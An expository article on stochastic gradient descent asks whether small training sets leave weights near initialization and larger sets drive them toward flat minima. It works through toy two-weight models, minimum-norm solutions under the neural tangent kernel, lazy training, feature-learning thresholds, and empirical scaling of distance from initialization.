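# Training-Set Size, Distance from Initialization and Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent

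## What does the account claim?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training a neural network. It starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and changes them in many small steps, each computed from a few training examples. One account ties the method's success to the size of the training set. According to this account, SGD fits a small set quickly and stops near its starting weights. With a large set, the weights keep moving until they reach a region where the loss is flat, and networks in flat regions do better on new data.

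### Loss, steps and epochs

Write w for the list of all the weights and n for the number of distinct training examples. For each example i, a loss ℓᵢ(w) measures how wrong the network's answer is. The training loss is the average:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w)

The gradient of L lists its slope in each weight, so a step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient exactly takes a pass through all n examples. SGD instead draws a batch of B examples, averages their gradients, and moves the weights by that average times a learning rate η:

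w ← w − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), summed over the batch

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) put the usual batch size at 32 to 512 in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. The batch gradient differs from the full gradient by a random error called gradient noise. When batches are much smaller than the training set, the ratio η/B, or temperature, sets the strength of this noise. An epoch is one pass through the training set and takes n/B steps. With B = 50, an epoch takes 1,200 steps on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and 12 steps on 600 of them. Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise because B = n.

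Many networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than training examples. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* gives the example of an image classifier with 269,722 weights, trained on the 50,000 small pictures in CIFAR-10's training set. Such a network can interpolate, or fit every training example, even when the labels are random. A low training loss therefore does not guarantee that the network will generalize, or perform well on data outside the training set. Many weight settings interpolate the same data, and how well the network generalizes depends on which of them SGD finds.

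### A picture with two weights

A model with two weights can illustrate the remaining terms. It outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), uses half the squared error as its loss, and starts at w = (0, 0). Its only training example is the input (1, 1) with correct answer 2. The loss is therefore ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Plotted against the two weights, the loss forms a straight valley with a level floor along this line. Gradient descent moves straight to the nearest point on the floor, (1, 1). The distance from initialization is the straight-line distance between the starting and final weights, which here is √2, or about 1.41. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proposed this distance as a measure of a trained network's effective capacity in *Generalization in Deep Networks*.

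When a second example is added, the input (1, −1), again with answer 2, only the weights (2, 0) fit both examples. The averaged loss is ½(w₁ − 2)² + ½w₂², a round bowl, and the distance from initialization is 2. Fitting also takes longer. With η = 0.1 and full batches, the distance between the weights and their final position shrinks to 1% of its starting value in 21 steps for one example and 44 for two. Gradient noise appears only with the second example. At batch size 1, the two examples' gradients point in different directions from the start, and both vanish at (2, 0), where the model fits both examples.

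The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along its principal directions. At the bottom of a valley, moving a distance δ along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λδ². The one-example valley has eigenvalues 2 (across) and 0 (along), and the two-example bowl has 1 and 1. Sharpness often means the largest eigenvalue. Basin volume is the size of the region around a solution where the training loss stays below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.02, the valley's basin is an endless strip 0.28 wide and the bowl's is a disc of radius 0.2. Adding the second example therefore made the solution flatter as measured by largest eigenvalue but sharper as measured by basin volume. Volumes differ enormously in a real network. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) observe in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a minimum twice as flat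 along each of N weights has 2ᴺ times the volume.

A different second example would give different numbers. The toy model also has the same curvature everywhere, so moving farther cannot bring the weights to a flatter region. The account depends on curvature that varies, as it does among the many valleys of a network's loss.

### Five claims

The account is a chain of five claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

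1. SGD fits a small training set in fewer steps than a large one.
2. Because it takes fewer steps, the weights stop closer to where they started.
3. A larger set prolongs training and keeps gradient noise alive, since some examples stay unfitted for longer.
4. Gradient noise moves the weights out of sharp regions and into flatter ones.
5. Flatter solutions generalize better.

Small training sets can be quicker to fit for reasons unrelated to noise. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, trained small networks on an artificial task called sparse parity, in which each input is a string of twenty values of +1 or −1 and the label is the product of six of them. Under full-batch gradient descent, training on 2¹⁴ examples converged in 1,500 steps, while training on all 2²⁰ possible inputs took more than 2,000. They trace the speed-up to chance imbalances in small samples,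 which make one layer grow faster and so help the other learn. Because this growth moves the weights faster, a run with fewer steps can move them as far as a longer run. Claim 2 therefore does not follow from claim 1 without some assumption about the size and direction of the steps.

Claim 3 depends on when training ends. If every run gets the same number of epochs, a training set ten times larger gets ten times more steps by arithmetic alone, but the difference disappears if every run gets the same number of steps. The claim is informative about learning only when each run continues until it has fitted its data equally well. Experiments in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* (2023) address this ambiguity and show that training-set size affects both the time to convergence and the noise level at which performance changes. However, a long run is not necessarily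 noisy, because the noise also depends on how much the gradients of individual examples differ.

Recent results on claim 4 conflict. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that with a higher η/B, training settles into one valley later and ends in a flatter region. They varied η and B but not n. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) gives a theoretical counterexample. It exactly solves a model of deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers, and shows that imbalanced label noise drives SGD towards sharper solutions in that model.

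Claim 5 raises a measurement problem. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Fan and colleagues point out that this rescaling can still change most measures of flatness. A link between flatness and generalization must therefore either hold under this rescaling or apply only to the solutions that training reaches.

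Networks trained on more examples usually do better on new data, but this doesn't test the chain, because more examples rule out more wrong answers however the weights move during training.

### Flatter on which loss?

The statement that more data leads to flatter minima is ambiguous, because changing the training set changes the loss function. It can mean that solutions from larger training sets are flatter when each is measured on the loss of the data that trained it (its own landscape), or when all are measured on the loss of one shared dataset (a common landscape). The two readings give different answers in the two-weight model, again with a threshold of 0.02.

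| Final weights | On the one-example loss | On the two-example loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), trained on one example | loss 0, endless strip | loss 1, above the threshold |
| (2, 0), trained on both examples | loss 0, endless strip | loss 0, disc of radius 0.2 |

When each solution is measured on the loss it was trained on, the solution from more data has the smaller basin, a disc rather than a strip. On the one-example loss, the two solutions have basins of the same size. On the two-example loss, they cannot be compared because (1, 1) no longer fits the data. The same weights, (2, 0), have a strip around them on the one-example loss and a disc on the two-example loss.

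Fan and colleagues argue that basins can be expected to shrink as data accumulates, because weight changes that made no difference to the old loss may spoil the fit to new examples. They add that shrinkage is not guaranteed when the loss is an average over examples. New examples dilute the old ones as well as adding constraints, which is why the largest eigenvalue fell in the two-weight model. Their experiments include networks trained on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST. All three look like acceptable solutions on the loss of the 1% subset, but only the network trained on all of MNIST does on the full dataset's loss.

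The reasoning behind claims 4 and 5 concerns movement and comparison within a single loss landscape. Keskar and colleagues changed the batch size and kept the data fixed, so all their solutions for a given task lay on the same landscape. The ambiguity arises only when n varies, because the landscape then changes too. A run on a large set could reach the flattest point in its landscape and still end up somewhere sharper than an ordinary point in a small set's landscape. The inference from "noise favours flat regions" to "more data gives flatter solutions" needs a further premise about how the landscape changes with n.

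### Where the pieces came from

No single paper appears to state all five claims. The account combines several lines of work, most of which held the training set fixed.

The connection between flatness and generalization is the oldest part of the account. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed looking for large connected regions of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. In *Flat Minima* (1997), they measure such a region by the largest axis-aligned box, centred on the weights, in which the network's outputs barely change. A larger box lets the weights be described in fewer bits. To transmit a weight, a sender repeatedly halves an interval until it fits inside the box, using one bit per halving, so doubling the allowed error in a weight saves one bit. A flat minimum therefore has a short description, and the minimum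 description length principle links short descriptions to good generalization. Gradient noise plays no part in this argument. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber looked for flatness deliberately, with an algorithm that adds a penalty on the precision of the weights to the training error.

Keskar and colleagues introduced the role of noise, proposing that it pushes SGD out of the basins of sharp minima until SGD reaches a minimum flat enough for it to stay there. They based this on experiments in which small batches led to flatter solutions than large batches did, and these solutions were 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights.

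The picture of training as a journey away from the start comes from Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*. They treat the weights as a particle wandering over a random mountain range. On level ground, a random walker's distance from its starting point grows as the square root of the number of steps t. In the mountains, ridges block the way, and longer journeys meet higher ones. To travel a distance d the particle must pass barriers of height about d^(α/2), where the number α describes how the heights of the landscape vary with distance. Passing a barrier takes a time exponential in its height, so t grows as exp(d^(α/2)). Inverting this gives

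d ~ (log t)^(2/α)

Hoffer and colleagues found that early in training, while the learning rate was still high, the distance from initialization grew as log t. This fits α = 2, which also matched their separate estimate from the statistics of the loss. The growth was logarithmic at every batch size they plotted, though the slopes differed.

With logarithmic growth, going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps adds only as much distance as going from 100 to 1,000, whereas on level ground each tenfold increase in steps would multiply the distance by about 3.2. Hoffer and colleagues inferred that reaching a minimum of width d takes about exp(d) steps. They call this argument informal, and it assumes that flat minima matter for generalization. They therefore offered a different explanation for the poor results of large batches, that large-batch runs take fewer steps over a fixed number of epochs. When they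 gave large-batch runs as many steps as small-batch ones, and also adjusted the learning rate and the way the network normalizes its activations, the gap in test performance closed.

This random walk does not depend on training-set size, which enters the account through the assumption that training on a larger set takes more steps. If the logarithmic law held throughout, a set ten times larger that needed ten times as many steps would increase the distance by a fixed amount, which is a modest effect.

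The mountain-crossing mechanism is also in doubt. Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *A Walk with SGD*, computed the loss at ten points between each pair of successive weight settings. They found that SGD bounced between the walls of a valley, well above its floor, and almost never crossed a barrier. VGG-11, an image classifier, crossed none in the 450 steps of its first epoch and 13 in its hundredth epoch. Because the test examines one step at a time, it is stronger evidence against leaps over barriers than against slow climbs spread over many steps. They propose that bouncing above an uneven floor lets SGD travel far from initialization and find flatter regions that generalize better. This is close to the later links of the chain, but they varied learning rate and batch size rather than training-set size.

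A short appendix passage in Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, comes closest to linking the amount of data to flatness. They trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on independently drawn training sets. Every network on the straight line between the two solutions had the same test error, and the two solutions were farther apart when the training sets were larger. Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that SGD explores a single basin of the test loss, and that the explored part is wider for larger training sets. However, this width is the distance between separate solutions, and it does not measure how fast the training loss rises around any one of them.

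## Why can a small training set be fitted close to initialization?

A network with hundreds of thousands of weights has far more than it needs to fit a few hundred examples. Each example places one condition on the weights, and small changes to many weights can add up to the change in output needed to meet that condition. How far the weights must move depends on the number of conditions and how much they conflict. A linear approximation of the network makes this relationship exact.

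### The shortest change that fits the data

Take a network with one output f(x; w) and starting weights w₀. For example i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at w₀, meaning the amount the output rises per unit change in each weight. If the weights change by a small vector Δ, then

f(xᵢ; w₀ + Δ) ≈ f(xᵢ; w₀) + gᵢ·Δ

Linearizing the network means treating this as exact. The result is linear in the weights, though it can still be a curved function of the input. Write rᵢ for the initial error, the correct answer minus the starting output. Fitting all n examples then means solving n equations:

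gᵢ·Δ = rᵢ, for i = 1, …, n

With more weights than examples, there are usually infinitely many solutions. To find the shortest, split any solution into a weighted sum of the gradients and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder adds length but changes no output on the training set, so the shortest solution has none. It must have the form Δ = Σ aᵢgᵢ. Substituting this into the equations gives Ka = r, where K is the n × n matrix of inner products gᵢ·gⱼ. If no gradient is a weighted sum of the others, K has an inverse, so a = K⁻¹r and

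‖Δ‖² = aᵀKa = rᵀK⁻¹r

In the two-weight model of the previous section, the gradients are the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both errors are 2. K therefore has 2 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The formula gives a squared distance of 4/2 = 2 for one example and 8/2 = 4 for two, which matches the distances √2 and 2 found there.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel used to compute K. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and under this one, inputs are similar when the same weight changes move both outputs.

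### Why gradient descent ends there

With squared error, each example pushes the weights along its own gradient gᵢ, in proportion to its current error, so every step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the gradients. Since Δ starts at 0, it is always such a sum, and the only such sum that fits the data is the shortest solution. A small enough learning rate drives the errors to zero, so gradient descent must end at that solution. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) gives this argument for linear regression and then extends it to nonlinear models.

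If SGD fits every example exactly, it ends at the same weights as full-batch descent, because a step on a batch also adds a weighted sum of gradients. As in the two-weight model, the curvature is also the same everywhere, so there is no flatter solution that gradient noise could move SGD toward.

The distance from initialization also depends on the loss. The hinge loss on an example is zero once the network classifies it correctly by a chosen margin, so SGD can overshoot the margin and stop beyond the nearest solution. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, never reaches zero at finite weights, so the distance depends on when training stops.

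### Adding an example never shortens the distance

Let Sₙ be the set of weights that fit the first n examples. Weights that fit the first n + 1 examples also fit the first n, so Sₙ₊₁ lies inside Sₙ. No point in Sₙ₊₁ can therefore be closer to the initial weights w₀ than the closest point in Sₙ, so the minimum distance stays the same or grows with each new example. This proof doesn't use linearity, so it holds for any network that can fit the data.

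The linear model also gives the size of the increase. Let Δₙ be the shortest change that fits the first n examples, and let e be the error that remains on the new example after that change. Let u be the part of the new gradient at right angles to all the old ones. Moving along u corrects the new output without disturbing the old ones, and the move has length |e|/‖u‖. It is at right angles to Δₙ, so by Pythagoras

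‖Δₙ₊₁‖² = ‖Δₙ‖² + e²/‖u‖²

A new example adds more distance the larger the network's error on it after fitting the others, and adds none if the network already predicts it correctly. For a given error, the example adds more distance if its gradient closely resembles those already present, because u is then short. If a network generalizes well, most new examples therefore add little distance.

### Two worked examples

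If all the gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and every initial error is 1 or −1, then K is the identity matrix and the distance is √n. Fitting 100 examples requires a distance of 10, and fitting 10,000 requires a distance of 100.

The table compares simpler cases with two examples whose gradients have length 1 and inner product 0.9. The step counts assume full batches, η = 0.1 and a loss equal to the average of half the squared errors.

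| Examples | Initial errors | Distance | Steps until errors fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 44 |
| Two, similarity 0.9 | 1 and 1 | 1.03 | 47 |
| Two, similarity 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 90 |
| Two, similarity 0.9 | 1 and −1 | 4.47 | 919 |

K has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. When the two errors are equal, they lie along the first eigenvector, and the squared distance is 2/1.9, or about 1.05. The same change in the weights corrects both outputs, so the second example is nearly redundant. When the errors are opposite, they lie along the second eigenvector, and the squared distance is 2/0.1 = 20. The distance is larger because the outputs must move in opposite directions, and only the small component in which the gradients differ can produce that change.

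Similar inputs with different labels therefore force the weights to move far from initialization. They also slow training, because each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ/n, which is close to 1 when λ is small. The conflict in the data causes both the long training and the long distance, and extra steps after the fit is complete would add no distance.

### Simple labels and random labels

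Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a version of the formula for a nonlinear network. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. Full-batch gradient descent trains the first layer on squared error. If the layer is wide enough and its starting weights are small, the distance from initialization is at most √(yᵀH⁻¹y) plus small corrections. Here y holds the labels, since the starting outputs are close to zero, and H is the value that K approaches as the network widens. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the entry of H is

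cos θ · (π − θ)/2π

A gradient similarity of 0.9 corresponds to inputs about 13 degrees apart.

The labels strongly affect how the distance grows with n. If they follow a linear function y = β·x, where β has length 1, Arora and colleagues' bound on √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is 3 for any number of examples. If they are instead independent random values of 1 and −1, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of the reciprocals of H's eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to n/2, so this sum is at least 2n, which gives a typical distance of at least 141 for 10,000 examples.

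On two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues found that the true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, and training on them was slower. Arora and colleagues also derived an upper bound on test error whose main term is √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n). Both this term and the measured test error rose as they randomized a larger share of the labels.

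Because the bound divides by n, it falls as the training set grows, as long as the weights' distance from initialization grows more slowly than √n. With a larger training set, the weights can therefore end up farther from initialization and the network can still generalize better, without any change in flatness. On clean labels, Nagarajan and Kolter measured growth in distance between n^0.25 and n^0.4, which is slower than √n.

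### When the linear picture holds

The linear model is accurate if the gradients barely change over the distance the weights move. Wide networks can meet this condition because the change needed to fit the data is spread over many weights. In Arora and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the total distance does not depend on width, while the bound on each neuron's movement shrinks as one over the square root of the width. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays constant throughout training. Each hidden activation changes less in wider layers, but the combined changes still alter the output.

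Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour lazy training and argued that its real cause is scale. Their test asks whether a gradient step reduces the loss substantially before it changes the gradients. For squared error, training is lazy when

‖r‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1

where Df collects the first derivatives of the outputs and D²f the second derivatives. Suppose the starting output is zero and a constant s multiplies the network's output. Both derivatives grow by a factor of s, so the ratio falls as 1/s, and so does the distance the weights travel. A short distance from initialization can therefore reflect a large output scale and have nothing to do with a small training set.

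One demonstration used only 15 training examples, labelled by a "teacher" network with three neurons. A student network with 20 neurons reached nearly zero training loss from both small and large starting weights. Its neurons moved to the teacher's three directions when the starting weights were small, but hardly moved and missed those directions when the starting weights were large.

Training-set size affects whether the approximation holds. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi point out that the length of the initial error vector grows as √n, so the gradients must stay well behaved over a region whose radius grows at least that fast. Arora and colleagues' proof of how quickly the loss falls requires a width that grows as n⁷ or faster. That condition is sufficient and probably far stronger than necessary, but at any fixed width the proof stops applying once the training set is large enough. In experiments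 with a large output scale, *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* found that the temperature at which networks stop being lazy falls roughly as n^−0.5, so quadrupling the data roughly halves that temperature.

Lazy networks can also perform much worse than ordinary ones. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in both regimes. VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with standard training and 61.7% when linearized, and a ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. The linearized networks fitted only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training data, so part of the gap comes from incomplete fitting. Chizat and colleagues attribute the incomplete fitting to poor conditioning, the small-eigenvalue problem in the worked example. A review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), also describes practical networks as often far from the lazy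 limit. It contrasts that limit with the feature-learning regime, in which a network's internal representations adapt to the task.

### How feature learning sets in as the training set grows

A lazy network can fit a small training set without learning the rule behind it. According to results summarized in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026), a fully connected lazy network trained on about d^ℓ examples with d-dimensional inputs can recover at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. With about d examples, it learns only the linear part of the target. Learning more from the same data requires feature learning or a suitable architecture, such as one that reuses weights across an image.

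In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) found that the change can be abrupt. They trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons on sparse parity, where the label was the product of 4 of the 35 input coordinates. With 100 examples, no neuron was strongly aligned with the target. Alignment appeared suddenly at a critical training-set size below 1,000 examples, and 9 neurons accounted for most of it. There are 52,360 possible products of four coordinates, and a lazy network that treats all coordinates alike would need at least roughly that many examples to single one out.

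Göring and colleagues attribute the small number of specialized neurons to a feedback loop. All the neurons respond to the same remaining errors, but a few happen to start out better aligned with the target, so they receive larger updates. As these few reduce the errors, the others receive smaller updates, and weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, keeps their weights small. In this experiment, moderate noise lowered the critical training-set size.

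This is evidence of a change of regime, but it doesn't measure distance from initialization. Göring and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent with weight decay and random noise, and the noise keeps every weight moving. Below the threshold, the weights still look like a random initialization, though each may have moved far from its own starting value. Their theory covers only two-layer networks, and they suggest it may suit sparse targets best.

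Other work explains the threshold as the point where a signal emerges from sampling noise. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) examined the eigenvalues of a matrix that estimates which features matter to the target. The informative eigenvalues could be distinguished from those produced by chance only when there were enough examples. The experiment used a spectral estimate instead of gradient training, so it shows when the data contain a detectable signal but not whether SGD would use it.

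Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate the threshold from the probability that a random network already matches the target closely. The required n is proportional to the negative logarithm of that probability, so squaring the probability doubles n. Their method is a heuristic for networks sampled from a Bayesian posterior, a common stand-in for networks after long noisy training. In a model where SGD uses a new example at each step, *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) finds that the number of examples needed for specialization grows as a power of the network's width. Because no example repeats, this result can't separate the effect of more data from that of more steps.

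### The nearest solution is only a lower limit

The monotonicity proof concerns the nearest weights that fit the data, but training may end at weights farther away. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi bound how much farther. Let s_min and s_max be the square roots of the smallest and largest eigenvalues of K, and suppose the corresponding values stay within this range throughout a neighbourhood of the starting weights. Every solution in that neighbourhood is then at least ‖r‖/s_max from the start. If the gradients also vary little there and the learning rate is small, gradient descent finds a solution at most s_max/s_min times as far away as the nearest one. In the example with similarity 0.9, this factor is about 4.4. Adding examples never lowers s_max or raises s_min, so the guarantee can only loosen as n grows.

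For SGD with one example per step, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a looser bound, under which the weights stay within a few multiples of ‖r‖/s_min of their initial values with high probability. Outside these conditions, the bound does not apply, and knowing the nearest solution helps little in predicting where SGD stops. Keskar and colleagues' small-batch runs ended much farther from initialization than their large-batch runs, although batch size does not affect where the nearest solution is.

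## How far do the weights travel as the training set grows?

The distance from the starting weights to the nearest solution can't shrink as examples are added, but the distance SGD travels has to be measured experimentally. In two papers, Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks using training sets of different sizes and recorded the distance from initialization.

### The measurements

In *Generalization in Deep Networks*, Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using batches of 64. They varied n and the number of units in each hidden layer (the width). Some runs minimized cross-entropy until the correct class's output exceeded every other output by a margin of at least 10 on 99% of the training examples. Others minimized squared error until it reached a fixed value, such as 0.001 on MNIST or 0.02 on CIFAR-10. With clean labels, the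 distance from initialization typically grew at a rate between n^0.25 and n^0.4.

In their later paper on uniform convergence, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network of width 1,024 on MNIST, one example at a time. The distance from initialization grew at least as fast as n^0.4, where n is the number of training examples, while test error fell as n^−0.43. The first layer's distance depended most strongly on n.

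| Experiment | Stopping rule | Growth in distance | Effect of 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, batch size 64 | fixed margin or fixed loss | n^0.25 to n^0.4 | 3.2 to 6.3 times as far |
| MNIST, width 1,024, batch size 1 | margin of 10 on 99% of examples | at least n^0.4 | at least 6.3 times |
| MNIST, squared error | average loss of 0.05 | at least n^0.3 | at least 4 times |

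At the rates in the first row, increasing the training set from 600 digits to 60,000 makes the weights travel roughly three to six times as far. Doubling the training set increases the distance by 19% to 32%.

Width had little effect on the distance, which stayed constant or fell as the layers widened, apart from a slight logarithmic rise in some very wide networks. This fits the linear theory, in which the bound on total distance does not depend on width. The distance grew more steeply with n in narrower networks.

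Nagarajan and Kolter found that the weights traveled farther when labels were corrupted, and that the effect was larger for larger training sets. They tested fully random labels on both datasets and partly random labels on two classes of MNIST. Distance therefore depends on the labels as well as on n, as the minimum-distance formula predicts. These runs stopped at a loss of 0.1, so the measured distances are probably shorter than the distance needed to memorize every random label.

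### How the stopping rule affects the result

A fixed margin makes runs only partly comparable, because it constrains the worst-fitted examples but not the typical one. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, the median margin grew at up to about n^0.2, or 2.5 times for 100 times the data. Networks trained on larger sets therefore fitted the typical example by a wider margin, which may explain some of the extra distance.

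A linearized network gives a rough estimate of how much the rule could matter. If its starting outputs are near zero, multiplying the weight change by a constant multiplies the margins by about the same constant. Dividing distance by median margin would then reduce growth of n^0.4 to about n^0.2. The estimate is only rough because real networks are not linear.

The distance from initialization still grew as n^0.3 or faster in the squared-error runs, even though squared error has a minimum at a finite distance. The growth is therefore not an artefact of cross-entropy, though its exponent depends on the loss and the stopping rule.

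### Do small training sets leave the weights near initialization?

In these measurements, the distance from initialization follows a power law in n, so each doubling of n multiplies the distance by the same factor, whether the set has 500 examples or 30,000. No threshold separates the small and large sets that the account contrasts, and they differ only in degree.

They also don't establish that either endpoint is "near" initialization, which requires comparing the distance with a reference length, usually the norm of the starting weights. Under a standard initialization, a square layer of width H starts with a norm of about √H, which is 16 for width 256 and 32 for width 1,024. Since the distance barely depends on width, it is about half as large relative to the starting norm in a network four times as wide. Raw and relative distance grow at the same rate within a single network, because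 its starting norm is fixed, but they can rank different networks in opposite orders.

One of the measurements does appear to have a threshold. In a network of width 256, Nagarajan and Kolter found that the distance from the origin, meaning the norm of the trained weights, grew at about n^0.42 once n exceeded 8,192. A smooth increase in distance from initialization can produce such a bend. If the weight change is roughly at right angles to the starting weights, Pythagoras gives

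‖w‖² ≈ ‖w₀‖² + ‖w − w₀‖²

If the starting weights have a norm of 30, a change of length 5 raises the norm only to 30.4, while a change of length 100 raises it to 104. The norm grows little until the change is about as large as the starting weights. A growth rate as high as n^0.42 therefore suggests that in this narrow network the change had become larger than the starting weights, so the weights were no longer near initialization by that measure.

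### A wider region and a worse bound

Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks on separate samples and, as mentioned in the first section, found that the two solutions lay farther apart for larger n. They also trained pairs on the same sample in two different orders. The distance between those solutions grew with n too, about as fast as the distance from initialization.

The reordered runs are more informative. Reordering the examples changes neither the loss nor the set of weights that minimize it, so the distance between the solutions must come from the order of SGD's steps. If two solutions are a distance D apart, at least one is D/2 or more from their common start. Some of the distance the weights travel therefore depends on the path SGD took, not only on how far they had to move to fit the data.

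Nagarajan and Kolter saw a paradox in how the region that SGD explores widens as the training set grows. This widening resembles the flatness that many researchers associate with good generalization, but it makes generalization harder to prove.

The difficulty is with uniform convergence, a method that bounds the gap between training and test error for every network in a set at once. The bound must hold for the worst network in the set, and a wider region can contain a worse one. The bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter evaluated divide by √n but multiply by the distance from initialization and by the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch an input. That product grew in proportion to n, so the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68 while the test error fell.

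A linear classifier from the same paper shows how a wide region and good generalization can coexist. Each input has a signal part, 2yu, where y is the label (1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It also has a noise part with a squared length of about 32, spread over far more than n coordinates. The weights start at zero, and training adds y times each input to them.

- The signal weights end at 2nu, with length 2√n. The noise weights are a sum of n nearly perpendicular vectors, with length about √(32n). The distance from initialization is therefore about 6√n.
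- A second sample gives the same signal weights and unrelated noise weights. The two solutions are about √(64n) = 8√n apart.
- On a new input the signal contributes 4y and the noise almost nothing, so both solutions classify it correctly. So does every point on the line between them, since averaging leaves the signal weights unchanged.

If the sign of the noise part is reversed in every training example, the signal still contributes 4y, but the noise contributes about −32y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The altered set is as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound must allow for both sets, so it is nearly useless even though the test error is tiny.

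The objective in this example is linear in the weights, so it has no curvature. The explored region widens as √n without any minimum becoming flatter. Most of the distance comes from noise that the classifier learned from its training sample, and this noise does no harm on new data.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks behave similarly, with a simple overall fit and many tiny fluctuations around the training points. They tested this on a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network's error on ordinary test points fell as n grew, but it misclassified every point in a set made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label.

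### Straight paths often break in other networks

The single-basin picture does not hold for all networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on disjoint halves of a dataset. With batches of 32, they found loss barriers between the two solutions for every type of network they tested except those with one hidden layer. Larger batches or lower learning rates removed some of the barriers.

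Nagarajan and Kolter's networks had several hidden layers, so depth alone cannot explain the difference. Hepburn and colleagues found that rescaling the pixel values could also lead the two copies of a fully connected network to different minima, and that batch normalization, which standardizes activations within each batch, led them to the same minimum again. They also cite an earlier experiment in which copies trained with different random batches reached different minima in every network tested except LeNet, a small image classifier, on MNIST, so MNIST may be an unusually favourable case.

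In deeper networks, runs from the same initialization can end in different basins, and the early part of training seems to determine which basin a run enters. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which copies of ResNet-20, an image classifier, trained on the same data order up to a chosen epoch and on different orders afterward. Straight lines of low loss connected the final networks only if the shared period was long enough, though it could be short compared with the whole run.

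### Distance is different from forgetting

Weights can travel far from their starting point and still depend on it. In *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) found that smaller batches weaken this dependence, at a speed proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size (η/B).

Their simplest example has two weights, a and b, and the output abx. Both training examples have the input 1, but one has the label 1 and the other −1. The average loss is lowest when the output is zero, which happens whenever ab = 0. Suppose training starts at a = 2 and b = 1 and uses half the squared error as its loss. Full-batch descent with small steps reaches about (1.73, 0), a distance of 1.04 from the start, and stops there because the gradients from the two examples cancel. The final value of a depends on the starting weights.

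When SGD uses one example at a time, the gradients never cancel. The first example pushes b off zero, and the second pushes it back while slightly reducing a. Near b = 0, one pass through both examples multiplies a by about 1 − η². Both weights therefore drift towards zero from any start, so their final values don't depend on the initialization. SGD also moves the weights farther in this example, and this run ends about 2.24 from where it began.

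Beneventano and colleagues proved a related result for deep linear networks, concerning the first-layer weights attached to inputs that are irrelevant to the target. Gradient descent shrinks these weights, and SGD shrinks them by an extra amount proportional to η²/B per step, or η/B when the learning rate times the number of steps is held fixed. In experiments on networks with 15 inputs, of which only 5 mattered, full-batch descent left the irrelevant weights at values that depended on their initialization, while small-batch SGD kept shrinking them. The pattern held across four random initializations.

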